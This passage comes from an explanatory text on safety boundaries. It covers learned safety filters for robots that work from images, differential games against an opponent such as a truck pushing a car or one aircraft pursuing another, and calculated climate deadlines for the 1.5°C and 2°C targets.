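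Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that could only steer, because a grid calculation could supply the true boundary. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A learned filter with access to the true state wrongly classified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 viable starting states, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240 cases and the other filter in 246. When the training recordings contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This enlarged the unsafe region, as leaving out a control does in an exact calculation.

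In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip, so the filter detected the crossing as it happened, although this time there was no exact boundary to check it against. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

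The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately poor control program spilled some in about 73% of attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer, although with one of them it did intervene before the spill. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned parts leave the method without a formal guarantee.

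Later designs make such filters more flexible. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) corrects actions smoothly instead of switching at the last moment, and *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change the constraint by giving an image of what to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) accepts a written constraint, but its experiments use fully observable environments, so they do not test hidden hazards.

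### Hazards that the camera misses

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested safety filters on two kitchen tasks in which an ordinary camera cannot capture the information needed to judge safety. In the first, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that also used an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials. It often intervened before the wax overheated, but it had learned to leave the pan in place as the "safe" action.

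Kim and colleagues then trained a third filter to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones, and gave it only the ordinary camera during the trials. It lifted the pan every time, though earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The extra training had taught it to lift the pan, but it still could not determine from ordinary images when that was necessary.

In the second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. The camera could detect a spill but not predict one. The camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger did so only once.

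Kim and colleagues corrected for this optimism by using 50 recorded spills to set a lower risk threshold for the filter to intervene. The version with touch and the camera-only version then each poured from a full bottle in 14% of trials. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the version with touch poured in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%. The camera-only filter could not tell the bottles apart, so it could prevent most spills only by also blocking most harmless pours.

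Classical estimators such as the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate and its uncertainty with each measurement, start from a designer's list of hidden quantities. Kim and colleagues call these *known unknowns*. A learned latent state, however, may omit temperature, which makes temperature an *unknown unknown*, and the filter's uncertainty estimate then doesn't cover it.

An encoder can also discard information about a hazard that the camera captured. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball moving through a maze with one randomly placed block. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells, some of which mixed safe and unsafe cases. To let no hazard through, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in the mixed cells. With the latent state that the ball's planner used,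 at least 96% of safe cases were in mixed cells. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced this to about 45%.

They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. Although the block was visible in the images, a filter using the planner's latent state classified the push the same way in both scenes of every pair, while one using the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

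| | Planner's latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 72% |

Both filters had thresholds set to accept about 2% of hazards, and both met that target overall. The acceptance rate was much higher, however, for the one hazard that the planner's latent state left out. The results come from a single simulated environment, but they show that a filter can meet its overall error target while barely detecting a particular hazard.

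### When predictions go wrong, and when they do not

When a filter's estimate of the latent state may be wrong, the filter can check several possible states. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Their filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest V. The radius grows with the errors, so the filter rarely interferes when predictions are accurate and becomes more cautious when they are not.

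*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains several predictors and treats disagreement among them as a sign of danger. Cao and Bansal tested it on a simulated car entering a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors all made the same mistake, so they kept agreeing until the car crashed. The filter based on observed errors reacted in time.

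In another simulation, an arm had to carry a globe past a vase. The original latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted "beyond the point of no return", while the new one acted earlier. Cao and Bansal also tested a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin, delaying the images by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second. With this delay, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best earlier filter. Its extra caution left more tasks unfinished in simulation, and the method has no formal safety guarantee. It also can't respond until a prediction has failed.

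Some hidden hazards never cause a prediction to fail. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian describe a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m either side of the centre. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. Two runs start with the pole in the same position, but one cart is at rest in the centre and the other is 1.5 m out and moving outward at 0.5 m/s. The latent states are identical throughout and the predictions are exact, yet the first cart runs off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second runs off the other end after 1.8 seconds.

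A monitor that receives only the latent states and the controls cannot distinguish two such runs, even if one is safe and the other fails. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove this for a system whose hidden quantity is not reflected in the latent state, grows on its own and can reduce safety without limit. If the hidden quantity decays, a designer can allow for it with a fixed margin, much as the driver allows 3 m for the distance sensor.

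They also trained 60 encoders for the cart, half of them with an added requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. Safety was measured on a scale from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its edge. Without the requirement, states that the encoder represented almost identically could differ in safety by about 0.80, equivalent to 1.6 m of track, while the typical figure with it was 0.03. These figures are estimates from sampled runs, not proven bounds. Average prediction error was, if anything, slightly higher for the encoders that kept the cart's position, so someone choosing an encoder by its prediction accuracy could easily have picked one that didn't.

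## When an opponent is acting

Suppose the driver approaching the wall has perfect instruments, but a truck has come up behind the car and its driver wants a crash. The truck can push the car forward with an acceleration of up to w m/s², and the truck driver decides how hard to push at each moment. Against full braking and a full push, the car slows at a − w instead of a, so the car's driver can be sure of stopping only if

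d ≥ v² / (2(a − w))

The table gives this boundary for a car at 20 m/s with brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s².

| Strongest push (m/s²) | Boundary at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 m |
| 3 | 40 m |
| 5 | 67 m |
| 7 | 200 m |
| 7.9 | 2,000 m |
| 8 | No distance is safe |

Equal increases in the push move the boundary farther as the push approaches the strength of the brakes. Going from 0 to 0.9 m/s² moves it about 3 m, while going from 7 to 7.9 m/s² moves it 1,800 m. At 8 m/s² the brakes only cancel the push, so a moving car never slows down. Every moving car is then past the point of no return, and only a car that is already standing still is safe. At 9 m/s² the truck pushes even a parked car into the wall, taking 14 seconds from 100 m away.

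### The game and its barrier

This is a differential game of the kind that Isaacs studied at RAND. The driver chooses a control u, the opponent chooses an action p from a set of permitted actions, and the dynamics are dx/dt = f(x, u, p). The *guaranteed kernel* contains the states from which the driver can keep the system in the constraint set whatever the opponent does:

Guar(K) = { x₀ : ∃ policy, ∀ permitted opposing actions, ∀ t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ K }

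The robust kernel for unknown brakes had almost the same formula, but there the unknown was a fixed number. An opponent can change p at any moment and in response to the driver.

*Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) extends the viability algorithm to such games. The players are Ursule, who wants the system to reach a target, and Victor, who wants it to stay away. Each pass deletes every state in which Ursule has a move that Victor cannot answer by steering to a remaining state. For the car on the grid, suppose the driver can cut the speed by up to 2 per step and the truck can raise it by up to 1. A car at speed 3 then needs 3 m of road to stop, instead of the 1 m it would need without the truck. The net braking is the same as in the original example, so the algorithm deletes the same states.

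The value function also carries over. Only the Hamiltonian changes, because the opponent now picks the action that is worst for the driver:

H(x, t) = max over u of ( min over p of ∇V · f(x, u, p) )

For the car and the truck, V is d − v²/(2(a − w)). If the driver brakes at rate b and the truck pushes at rate p, V changes at the rate

−v + v × (b − p) / (a − w)

The driver maximizes this by choosing b = a, and the truck driver minimizes it by choosing p = w. These choices make it zero, as the Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires.

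At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, with w = 3, the car is on the boundary, and V stays at zero while the car's driver brakes and the truck driver pushes as hard as they can. If the car's driver eases off the brakes, V falls. If the truck driver stops pushing, V rises at 12 m/s. Isaacs called such a boundary a *barrier*, and *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) describes it as semi-permeable, meaning that the driver can keep the system from crossing it from the safe side and the opponent can keep the system from crossing back.

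Failure may still be avoidable from a state outside the guaranteed kernel. At 30 m the truck driver can force a crash but may decide not to, and without a push the car needs only 25 m. In the terms of *Victory and Defeat in Differential Games* (Aubin, 1988), the car's driver "may win" from 30 m, because some combination of the two players' choices avoids the crash. From 24 m the driver must lose, because no combination avoids it. A claim that it is too late therefore needs more support when an opponent is involved. It may mean that the opponent can now force a failure, or that failure will happen even if the opponent gives up.

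### Who knows whose move

A car approaches a fork too fast to stop, and an opponent can lower a barrier across one of the branches. If the opponent must lower it before the car reaches the fork, the driver sees the barrier and takes the other branch. If the opponent can wait until the car has entered a branch, the opponent blocks that branch and the car crashes. Whether the driver is safe therefore depends on when the opponent must act, even with the same roads, speeds and barriers.

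Definitions of the kernel can hide this difference. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* requires that for every schedule of disturbances there is a schedule of controls that keeps the system safe. Read literally, this definition counts the fork as safe in both cases because one branch is always open, even though a driver who has to choose first cannot know which. Game theorists avoid the problem with *non-anticipative strategies*, which let a player respond to the other's moves so far but not to future ones.

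The order can also matter within a single instant. Suppose a saboteur can reverse the car's steering at will, so that its sideways speed is u × p, where u and p are each +1 or −1. The driver needs to move in the positive direction. A driver who can see the saboteur's current choice will match it and get +1. A saboteur who can see the driver's current choice will do the opposite and get −1. In symbols:

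max over u of ( min over p of u × p ) = −1

min over p of ( max over u of u × p ) = +1

*Isaacs's condition* is that the two orders always give the same result for ∇V · f. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, points out that it holds for *separable* systems, whose velocity is the sum of one term that depends on the control and another that depends on the opponent. The car and truck form a separable system because the truck's push subtracts from the car's braking. Full braking is best whatever the truck does, so the driver would gain nothing from seeing the push in advance.

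If the condition fails, the analyst has to decide which player gets the advantage. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) give it to the opponent, who knows the driver's current control as well as the state. They do this because they would rather overestimate the unsafe set than underestimate it. The Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon University describes the advantage as small, but it decides the outcome in the steering example.

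*Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) instead lets the players choose at random. If both drivers in the steering example did so, the car would move the right way half the time. Randomising can give such a game a single expected outcome, but a driver who needs a guarantee can't rely on an average.

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) notes that even when Isaacs's condition holds, the order of play matters if the players must commit to whole schedules in advance. A runner who has to announce an escape route before setting off is easier to catch than one who can react to the pursuer.

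### Two aircraft

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin tested their method on a pursuit between two aircraft at the same altitude. Each flies at a constant speed and can only turn. The pursuer tries to come within a certain distance of the evader, which counts as a collision. Only their relative positions matter, so three numbers describe the state. They are how far the pursuer is ahead of the evader (x), how far it is to one side (y), and the angle between their headings (ψ). If both fly at speed 5, the evader turns at rate u and the pursuer turns at rate p, then

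dx/dt = −5 + 5 cos ψ + u × y

dy/dt = 5 sin ψ − u × x

dψ/dt = p − u

The two turn rates never multiply each other, so the system is separable and the order of moves makes no difference.

In the test, a collision meant coming within 5 units, and each aircraft could turn at any rate from −1 to +1. Mitchell reports that the unsafe set stopped growing at a horizon of about 2.6 time units, so a pursuer who cannot force a collision within that time can never force one. For comparison, either aircraft needs 3.1 time units to reverse direction. The set extends much further in front of the evader than behind it because the evader always moves forward.

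This game has a known solution, so Mitchell and colleagues could check the result against about 240,000 points on the exact boundary. The average error was under 3% of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. As with other standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers, the errors could be in either direction.

They also applied the method to flight records from the control centre that covers northern California and Nevada. US rules require a horizontal separation of five nautical miles. For each pair of aircraft, the researchers played the game twice, once with each aircraft as the pursuer, and reported a conflict if either was in the other's unsafe set. In about 1,600 cases, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues don't say how many of the cases were real conflicts, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

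One of the conflicts was between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and another from Anchorage to Los Angeles. The controller resolved it by telling the San Francisco flight to descend. Aircraft in the model could only turn, so the model's unsafe set included states from which a real crew could escape by changing altitude.

Games with many more state variables need other methods. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) uses ellipsoids to build an inner approximation of the safe set for a twelve-dimensional quadrotor in unknown wind. The method works only for linear dynamics.

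### A committee that disagrees about a lake

The "opponent" in a guaranteed kernel can also be a disagreement. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, imagine a committee that manages a lake polluted by phosphorus, much of it from farms. The members agree on the state, which consists of the phosphorus input L and the concentration in the water P. They also agree on what is acceptable and on how quickly they can change the input. They disagree about how the lake responds:

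dP/dt = −b × P + L + r × P^q / (m^q + P^q)

The lake loses phosphorus at rate b. The last term is phosphorus that the lake recycles, for instance from its sediments. This term is at most r and equals r/2 when P equals m. A larger q makes it rise more steeply with P.

Alvarez and colleagues show that the committee can fail if it tries to stay within the states that every member considers viable. In their example, a mayor and a farmers' representative use different values of b and r, and the lake is in a state that both consider viable. Under the mayor's model, the committee has to cut the input as fast as it can, but this cut will take the lake into states that the farmers' representative considers lost.

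Alvarez and colleagues therefore treat the members' models as the moves of an opponent, who can switch between them at any time. Any state in the guaranteed kernel is then acceptable to every member, so the committee can agree on a policy without settling whose model of the lake is right. This definition of the guaranteed kernel is stricter than Cardaliaguet and colleagues', because Victor can see each of Ursule's moves before answering, while the committee needs a control that works without knowing which model is true.

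Alvarez and colleagues applied the method to Lake Bourget in France, with four hypothetical members. The input had to stay at or above 25 tonnes a year so that farming could continue, and the concentration had to stay at or below 24.76 micrograms per litre. Some members allowed b or q to be anywhere between 2.2 and 2.3, and one used a different formula for recycling. They plot the resulting kernels without giving their areas, so the plots do not show by what percentage the disagreement shrank the guaranteed kernel. With a stricter limit of 15.0 micrograms per litre, that kernel still contained some states. When Alvarez and colleagues also let m vary between 26 and 27, the program found no safe states.

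That last result looks doubtful. With the input at its minimum and the concentration at 15.0 micrograms, the published equations make the concentration fall by at least 1.1 micrograms a year for every combination of parameters in the stated ranges. Holding the input at its minimum should therefore keep the lake within the limit. The kernel may have come out empty because of how the program approximates the lake on a grid, not because the members disagree too much.

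The committee in this example has no opponent, but a group of farmers who ignored the agreement would be one. The committee can reduce the input by at most about 1.6 micrograms per litre each year. If the farmers could add more than that every year, the committee would be in the same position as the driver facing a push of 9 m/s².

### What the defender has to know

None of these calculations requires the defender to know the opponent's motives or how likely each action is, because the guarantee covers every permitted sequence of actions. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) treats any disturbance "in a worst-case or adversarial fashion", and Kaynama and colleagues assume only that the disturbance's values stay within a known set.

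The defender does need that set and a model of what each action in it does. If the truck can push harder than the driver assumed, the guarantee fails, just as it did when the hire car's brakes were weaker than assumed.

Past behaviour is weaker evidence about an opponent than about the weather. If the strongest gust in fifty years pushed the car at 3 m/s², a gust of 5 m/s² is probably rare. But a truck driver who has never pushed the car harder than 3 m/s² may be waiting to push harder until the car is too close to the wall to stop.

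The opponent may also become stronger during the game. Suppose the truck's maximum push is 3 m/s² when the driver starts braking and then rises by 1 m/s² every second. A driver who measured it at the start would put the boundary at 40 m, but no distance is safe, because the car slows to 7.5 m/s after five seconds, when the push matches the brakes, and then speeds up again. If the driver knows that the truck's engine can never push harder than 7 m/s², braking from 200 m is still enough, however quickly the push grows. A defender can therefore have a guarantee against an opponent who is getting stronger, but only if the defender knows an upper limit on the opponent's strength and that limit is low enough.

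Omitting an opponent's action from the model can be worse than setting a bound slightly wrong. If the truck driver can cut the car's brake line, that changes the car driver's control set, and the 200 m boundary no longer holds. Likewise, a pursuing aircraft that can speed up may be able to catch an evader from outside the set that Mitchell and colleagues calculated.

### When the opponent controls the instruments

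In standard differential games, both players know the state exactly and immediately, as Bernhard explains. If the speedometer can be off by 2 m/s and the distance sensor by 3 m, as in the earlier example, the driver has to allow more room. With a push of up to 3 m/s² as well, a driver who sees 20 m/s on the speedometer can be sure of stopping only if the distance display shows at least 51.4 m.

This figure already assumes the worst possible errors, so it remains valid if the opponent chooses the errors within the same limits. Averaging 100 readings with independent random errors makes the typical error ten times smaller, but an opponent can shift all 100 in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that shift.

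If the falsification has no limit, the display can show 500 m until the moment of impact. The driver's information set then includes every distance, so the driver can never be certain that a moving car is safe, even though the brakes and the true boundary have not changed.

Corrupted observations can also take away the defender's ability to respond. If the saboteur who reverses the steering has to choose a setting before the driver does, a driver who can see which way the car is moving will correct the steering, but one with a falsified display can only guess. Hiding the move therefore gives the saboteur the same benefit as moving second.

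The survey *Some Recent Aspects of Differential Game Theory* treats games in which the players have different information as a separate topic. Jimenez (2021) proves that a game still has a well-defined value in one such case, where each player receives different information about the starting position. The proof assumes that the starting position is drawn from a given probability distribution, which a defender does not have when the opponent can write anything on the display.

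### When the disturbance is not hostile

Planning for the worst case can be far too cautious if nobody is trying to cause a failure. Suppose gusts of wind replace the truck, and in each tenth of a second the wind pushes the car at either 0 or 3 m/s² with equal probability. The car typically stops in about 31 m. It would need the full 40 m only if the wind pushed at 3 m/s² in all 40 tenths of a second before it stopped. If the gusts are independent, the chance of that is about one in a trillion.

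The method can be even more pessimistic about a quantity that is unknown but constant. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that treating such a quantity as an opponent's move lets it change abruptly at any time. For example, suppose a steady wind would hold a crane's hanging load 10 cm to one side. If that wind starts suddenly and then stays constant, the load swings out by at most 20 cm. If the wind instead reverses at the end of every swing and there is no friction, the load reaches 20 cm, then 40 cm, then 60 cm, and so on without limit. A game that lets the wind reverse freely therefore has an empty guaranteed kernel for any limit on the swing.

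Planning for the worst case sometimes causes little unnecessary caution, as the three false alarms in the air-traffic test suggest, but it can also cause a lot. A driver who plans for a push of 7 m/s² has to start braking at 200 m, even if the push never comes. The guarantee doesn't depend on the opponent's intentions, but knowing them can still be valuable, because a driver who is sure that nobody is hostile can use probabilities and accept a much shorter distance.

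It is risky to treat an opponent as a random disturbance. A driver who starts braking at 35 m in the gusty wind will stop before the wall more than 99% of the time. But a truck driver pushing no harder than the strongest gust can make the same car hit the wall at 7 m/s every time.

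## Climate deadlines as calculated points of no return

The climate does not react to what governments plan, so researchers can treat its variations as random and require a good chance of success instead of a guarantee. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to calculate the last year in which cuts to greenhouse gases could start and still keep global warming within a chosen limit. A follow-up study in 2018 put the deadline for 2°C at 2035, a date that depends as much on the study's assumptions about policy as on the physics.

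### Two ways of being too late

A climate model with random variation gives a spread of possible temperatures for each year. Van Zalinge and colleagues call the climate viable in a given year if enough of that spread lies below the limit:

P(temperature ≤ limit) ≥ β

They usually set β at 90%. In the terms used so far, a year that passes the test is acceptable rather than viable, because the test doesn't account for what people could still do about later years. The test is also applied to each year separately, so the risks can add up over time.

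People's options come in with the deadline. Suppose greenhouse gases follow a fixed scenario until some year, when people switch to the steepest cuts on a list of mitigation scenarios. The point of no return is the first year in which even that switch fails. Van Zalinge and colleagues define failure in two ways:

1. The climate is out of bounds for more than a tolerated number of years, such as 20.
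2. The climate is out of bounds in 2100.

The first definition caps the number of years the temperature can stay above the limit, while the second would accept fifty such years as long as the temperature came back down by 2100. If the first allows no years above the limit, it gives the edge of the viability kernel along that scenario. The second gives the edge of a capture basin with a fixed arrival date and no constraint before that date.

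Testing only the steepest cuts is normally enough, for the same reason that testing full braking was enough for the car.

### A climate in one equation

Van Zalinge and colleagues first used a model in which a single temperature T stands for the whole climate:

c × dT/dt = Q × (1 − α(T)) + G + A × ln(C/280) − σT⁴ + noise

The first term on the right is absorbed sunlight, where α is the fraction the planet reflects. The next two terms represent the greenhouse effect. C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), with other greenhouse gases converted to their CO₂ equivalent, and 280 ppm is the pre-industrial level. The planet radiates σT⁴ to space, and c is the heat needed to warm it by one degree.

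As ice melts, α falls and the planet warms further. In one version of the model, this feedback is strong enough that the planet can have two stable temperatures at the same concentration and may tip from the cooler to the warmer. In the other version, the planet has only one stable temperature at each concentration.

Before allowing any choice of policy, the researchers fixed a scenario and mapped which starting points would stay at or below 293 K (about 20°C) until 2200. In the version of the model that can tip, a world at 288 K and 400 ppm in 2030 has a better than 90% chance of doing so under RCP4.5, a scenario with roughly 4.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100. Under RCP6.0, where the extra heating is roughly 6 watts per square metre, no starting point in the range they examined has even a 50% chance.

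The table gives the deadlines under the first definition, with β set to 90% and the number of tolerated years set to 20. The steepest option removes 63% of the excess over 280 ppm every nine years.

| Scenario before action | One stable climate | Two stable climates |
|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | No deadline | No deadline |
| RCP4.5 | 2095 | 2088 |
| RCP6.0 | 2084 | 2080 |
| RCP8.5 | 2060 | 2056 |

The possibility of tipping brings the deadline forward by four to seven years, but the chosen tolerances change it far more. For RCP4.5 with two stable climates, the deadline is 2071 with no tolerated years and 2116 with 50. It is 2058 if the required probability is 99%, 2088 if it is 90%, and 2127 if it is 80%. To make the concepts visible, van Zalinge and colleagues gave the model more random variation than is realistic, so part of that 69-year range is artificial.

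### Too many dimensions for a kernel

Their second model, PlaSim, is a simplified simulation of the global atmosphere with about 100,000 variables, far beyond any grid. Applying stochastic viability theory to it directly produced nothing useful, so they turned to *linear response theory*. This assumes that small pushes on the climate add up, so that twice the push gives twice the warming:

ΔT(t) = ∫₀ᵗ G(s) × F(t − s) ds

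F is the *forcing*, or extra heating, and G(s) is the warming that remains s years after a brief pulse of forcing. In PlaSim, G(s) is close to 0.25 × e^(−s/4.69), so a constant forcing of 1 watt per square metre warms the model by 0.77°C after five years and 1.17°C eventually.

The researchers obtained G from 200 simulations in which CO₂ doubled instantly, and used it to predict the results of another 200 in which CO₂ rose by 1% a year. The predicted average was close, but the spread was only roughly right.

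Linear response theory gives the temperature along any scenario with very little computation. It locates the point where one path crosses the kernel's boundary, but it does not map the whole kernel.

*On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries* (Mathias, Anderies and Janssen, 2017) computes a whole viability kernel for a six-variable model of the climate and economy. Computing limits restricted the grid to 11 values per variable, which still gives 1.8 million states at every five-year step. The constraint was to keep CO₂ below 550 ppm until 2100. The lowest possible peak is 440 ppm if the world leaves its business-as-usual path in 2010, 495 ppm if it leaves in 2025, and 538 ppm, barely inside the limit, if it leaves in 2035.

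The kernel also depended on how quickly the rate of emission reduction could grow. Raising the maximum growth from 20% to 40% every five years enlarged the kernel more than raising it from 40% to 100%. Such a coarse grid may well misplace the kernel's boundary, but it shows how the boundary changes with many policies and starting points, which van Zalinge and colleagues' method does not.

The PlaSim calculation used the second definition, requiring a 90% chance that warming in 2100 is no more than 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. If people could control the CO₂ concentration directly, the deadline under RCP4.5 would be 2055. If they can control only emissions, and cut them by about 4% a year, it is 2026. For RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, the deadlines are 2029 and 2022.

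The first calculation is like letting a driver set the car's speed, while the second is like giving the driver only brakes. Falling emissions still add CO₂ to the air, so the concentration keeps rising for some time after cuts begin. That delay accounts for about 30 years.

Under RCP2.6, switching later to the steepest cuts on the list of controls, 4% a year, can result in less warming, because the scenario itself soon cuts emissions faster than that. The list did not include these faster cuts.

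Van Zalinge and colleagues attach little importance to the exact years. PlaSim warms too much in response to CO₂, so they scaled the forcing down to 60%. They also left out uncertainty about how much CO₂ the oceans and land absorb. Including it would probably have made the deadlines earlier.

### The 2035 deadline

Several of the same researchers then built a better model. In *The point of no return for climate action* (2018), Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues fitted seven equations with random terms to the results of dozens of full climate models. The equations were quick enough to run thousands of times for each policy.

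In Aengenheyster and colleagues' scenarios, emissions grow by 1% a year until action begins. The share of renewable energy then rises from 14% by a fixed number of percentage points a year. In the paper's equations, the share of fossil-fuel emissions captured and stored rises from zero at the same rate. Emissions take 43 years to reach zero at 2 points a year, which the researchers call moderate, and 17 years at 5 points. In a third, extreme case, all emissions stop at once.

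The table gives the latest starting dates for a 67% chance of meeting each target in 2100. "Removal" means also taking CO₂ out of the air on a large scale from 2061.

| Speed of action | 1.5°C | 1.5°C with removal | 2°C | 2°C with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 2018 | 2026 | 2035 | 2042 |
| 5 points a year | 2027 | 2036 | 2045 | 2052 |
| Emissions stop at once | 2034 | 2042 | 2051 | 2058 |

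These deadlines also depend on the required probability of meeting the target. With moderate action and no carbon removal, the deadline for staying below 2°C is 2040 for a 50% chance, 2026 for 90% and 2022 for 95%. For a 90% chance of staying below 1.5°C, moderate action without carbon removal was already too late when the study began.

A target can still be met after its deadline is missed, but the chance is lower. If moderate action starts in 2040 instead of 2035, the chance of meeting the 2°C target is still 47%, but the chance of meeting the 1.5°C target is only 2%.

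### Which part of the date is physics

The physical part of the calculation is a carbon budget, because warming depends mainly on the total CO₂ people emit and much less on when they emit it. Aengenheyster and colleagues found that people could emit 424 billion tonnes of carbon after 2015, or about 1,550 billion tonnes of CO₂, and still have a 67% chance of meeting the 2°C target. For 1.5°C, the budget is 198 billion tonnes of carbon.

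Calculating a deadline from an emissions budget requires counting what will be emitted while emissions fall to zero. If action starts in 2025, modelled emissions since 2015 already total 109 billion tonnes. Moderate action adds another 226 billion before emissions reach zero, and fast action adds 74 billion. The deadlines of 2035 and 2051 in the table differ only because of the assumed speed of the cuts.

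Aengenheyster and colleagues treat an immediate stop to emissions as the physical limit, but the resulting deadline of 2051 still depends on what people do, because it assumes that emissions grow by 1% a year until then. If emissions stayed at the model's 2015 level of about 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year, the carbon budget would last until about 2056. Removing CO₂ from the atmosphere also moves the supposed limit, to 2058. The paper's formula implies that this would mean removing roughly 240 billion tonnes of CO₂ by 2100.

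Choosing a realistic speed requires a judgement about politics and industry. In the figures Aengenheyster and colleagues use, the renewable share rose from 13.55% in 2005 to 14% in 2015, so "moderate" action means raising the share about 44 times faster. Rick van der Ploeg, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the European Geosciences Union's *Deadline for climate action* that this would be a large change. If it is not possible, the deadline is earlier than 2035.

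The 67% threshold is a choice about how much risk to accept, not a physical quantity or a forecast about policy. Raising it to 90% moves the deadline nine years earlier.

### Above 1.5°C with a way back

Long-term warming was reported at 1.4°C in September 2026, still below the 1.5°C limit (Carrier Management, 2026). But the United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* described a substantial exceedance of that limit as "imminent and unavoidable", according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). In the terms used here, the world was in an unviable state, like the undamaged car 24 m from the wall.

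Whether an outcome is "unavoidable" depends on which controls count as available. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* describes a pathway from an earlier UNEP report, *Limiting Overshoot*, that stays within the carbon budget. In it, global CO₂ emissions fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. This is physically possible, but Reisinger (2025) found no historical precedent for cuts fast enough to stay within the budget, and no scenario from the main climate-economy models that achieves them.

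The temperature can come back down after it passes a limit. Warming stops when net CO₂ emissions reach zero, and it reverses if people then keep removing more CO₂ than they emit, as SWP's *Overshoot* explains. In UNEP's lowest scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

The world may therefore have left the viability kernel for 1.5°C while remaining in the larger set from which it can return. Whether it is too late depends on which of van Zalinge and colleagues' two definitions is used. If no years above the limit are allowed, it is too late. If only the temperature in 2100 counts, it is not too late for a 50% chance of meeting the limit, but UNEP's scenario would fall short if the required chance were 67%.

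The second boundary is also getting closer. To follow the lowest scenario, the world must cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current national pledges would cut them by only 11% to 15%, Mail & Guardian reports. Every five years of CO₂ emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Reversing each 0.1°C requires removing about five years' worth of emissions, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). If countries met all their pledges and net-zero targets, warming would still reach about 2.1°C, and returning to 1.5°C would require removing roughly 30 years' worth of emissions.

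Even the lowest scenario requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ this century, or eight years' worth. (This is less than the five-year rule suggests for a fall from 1.7–1.8°C, but that range is a cautious figure for the peak, with a 66% chance of staying within it, while the return has only a 50% chance.)

Nobody knows whether people can remove that much. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* reports that removal reaches 8.8 billion tonnes a year by 2050 in the most ambitious scenarios, and that national plans fall short of what such pathways need. Storage may also run out. The science magazine Eos quotes UNEP's warning that merely holding net emissions at zero could fill the estimated capacity of the world's sedimentary basins by 2200. If removal falls short, the boundary for returning to 1.5°C is closer than the scenarios suggest.

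Leaving out a control has the opposite effect. Levitan (2026), in *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on "Inevitable" Overshoot of 1.5°C*, points out that *Limiting Overshoot* did not consider solar radiation modification, which would cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight.

According to *Stabilizing time-lagged climate impacts requires net-negative emissions for centuries* (Bednar, Baklanov and colleagues, 2026), sea-level rise and permafrost thaw will intensify for centuries even if warming stabilises at 1.5–2°C. A return to 1.5°C would therefore not reverse all the effects of warming.

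### How far the six conditions held

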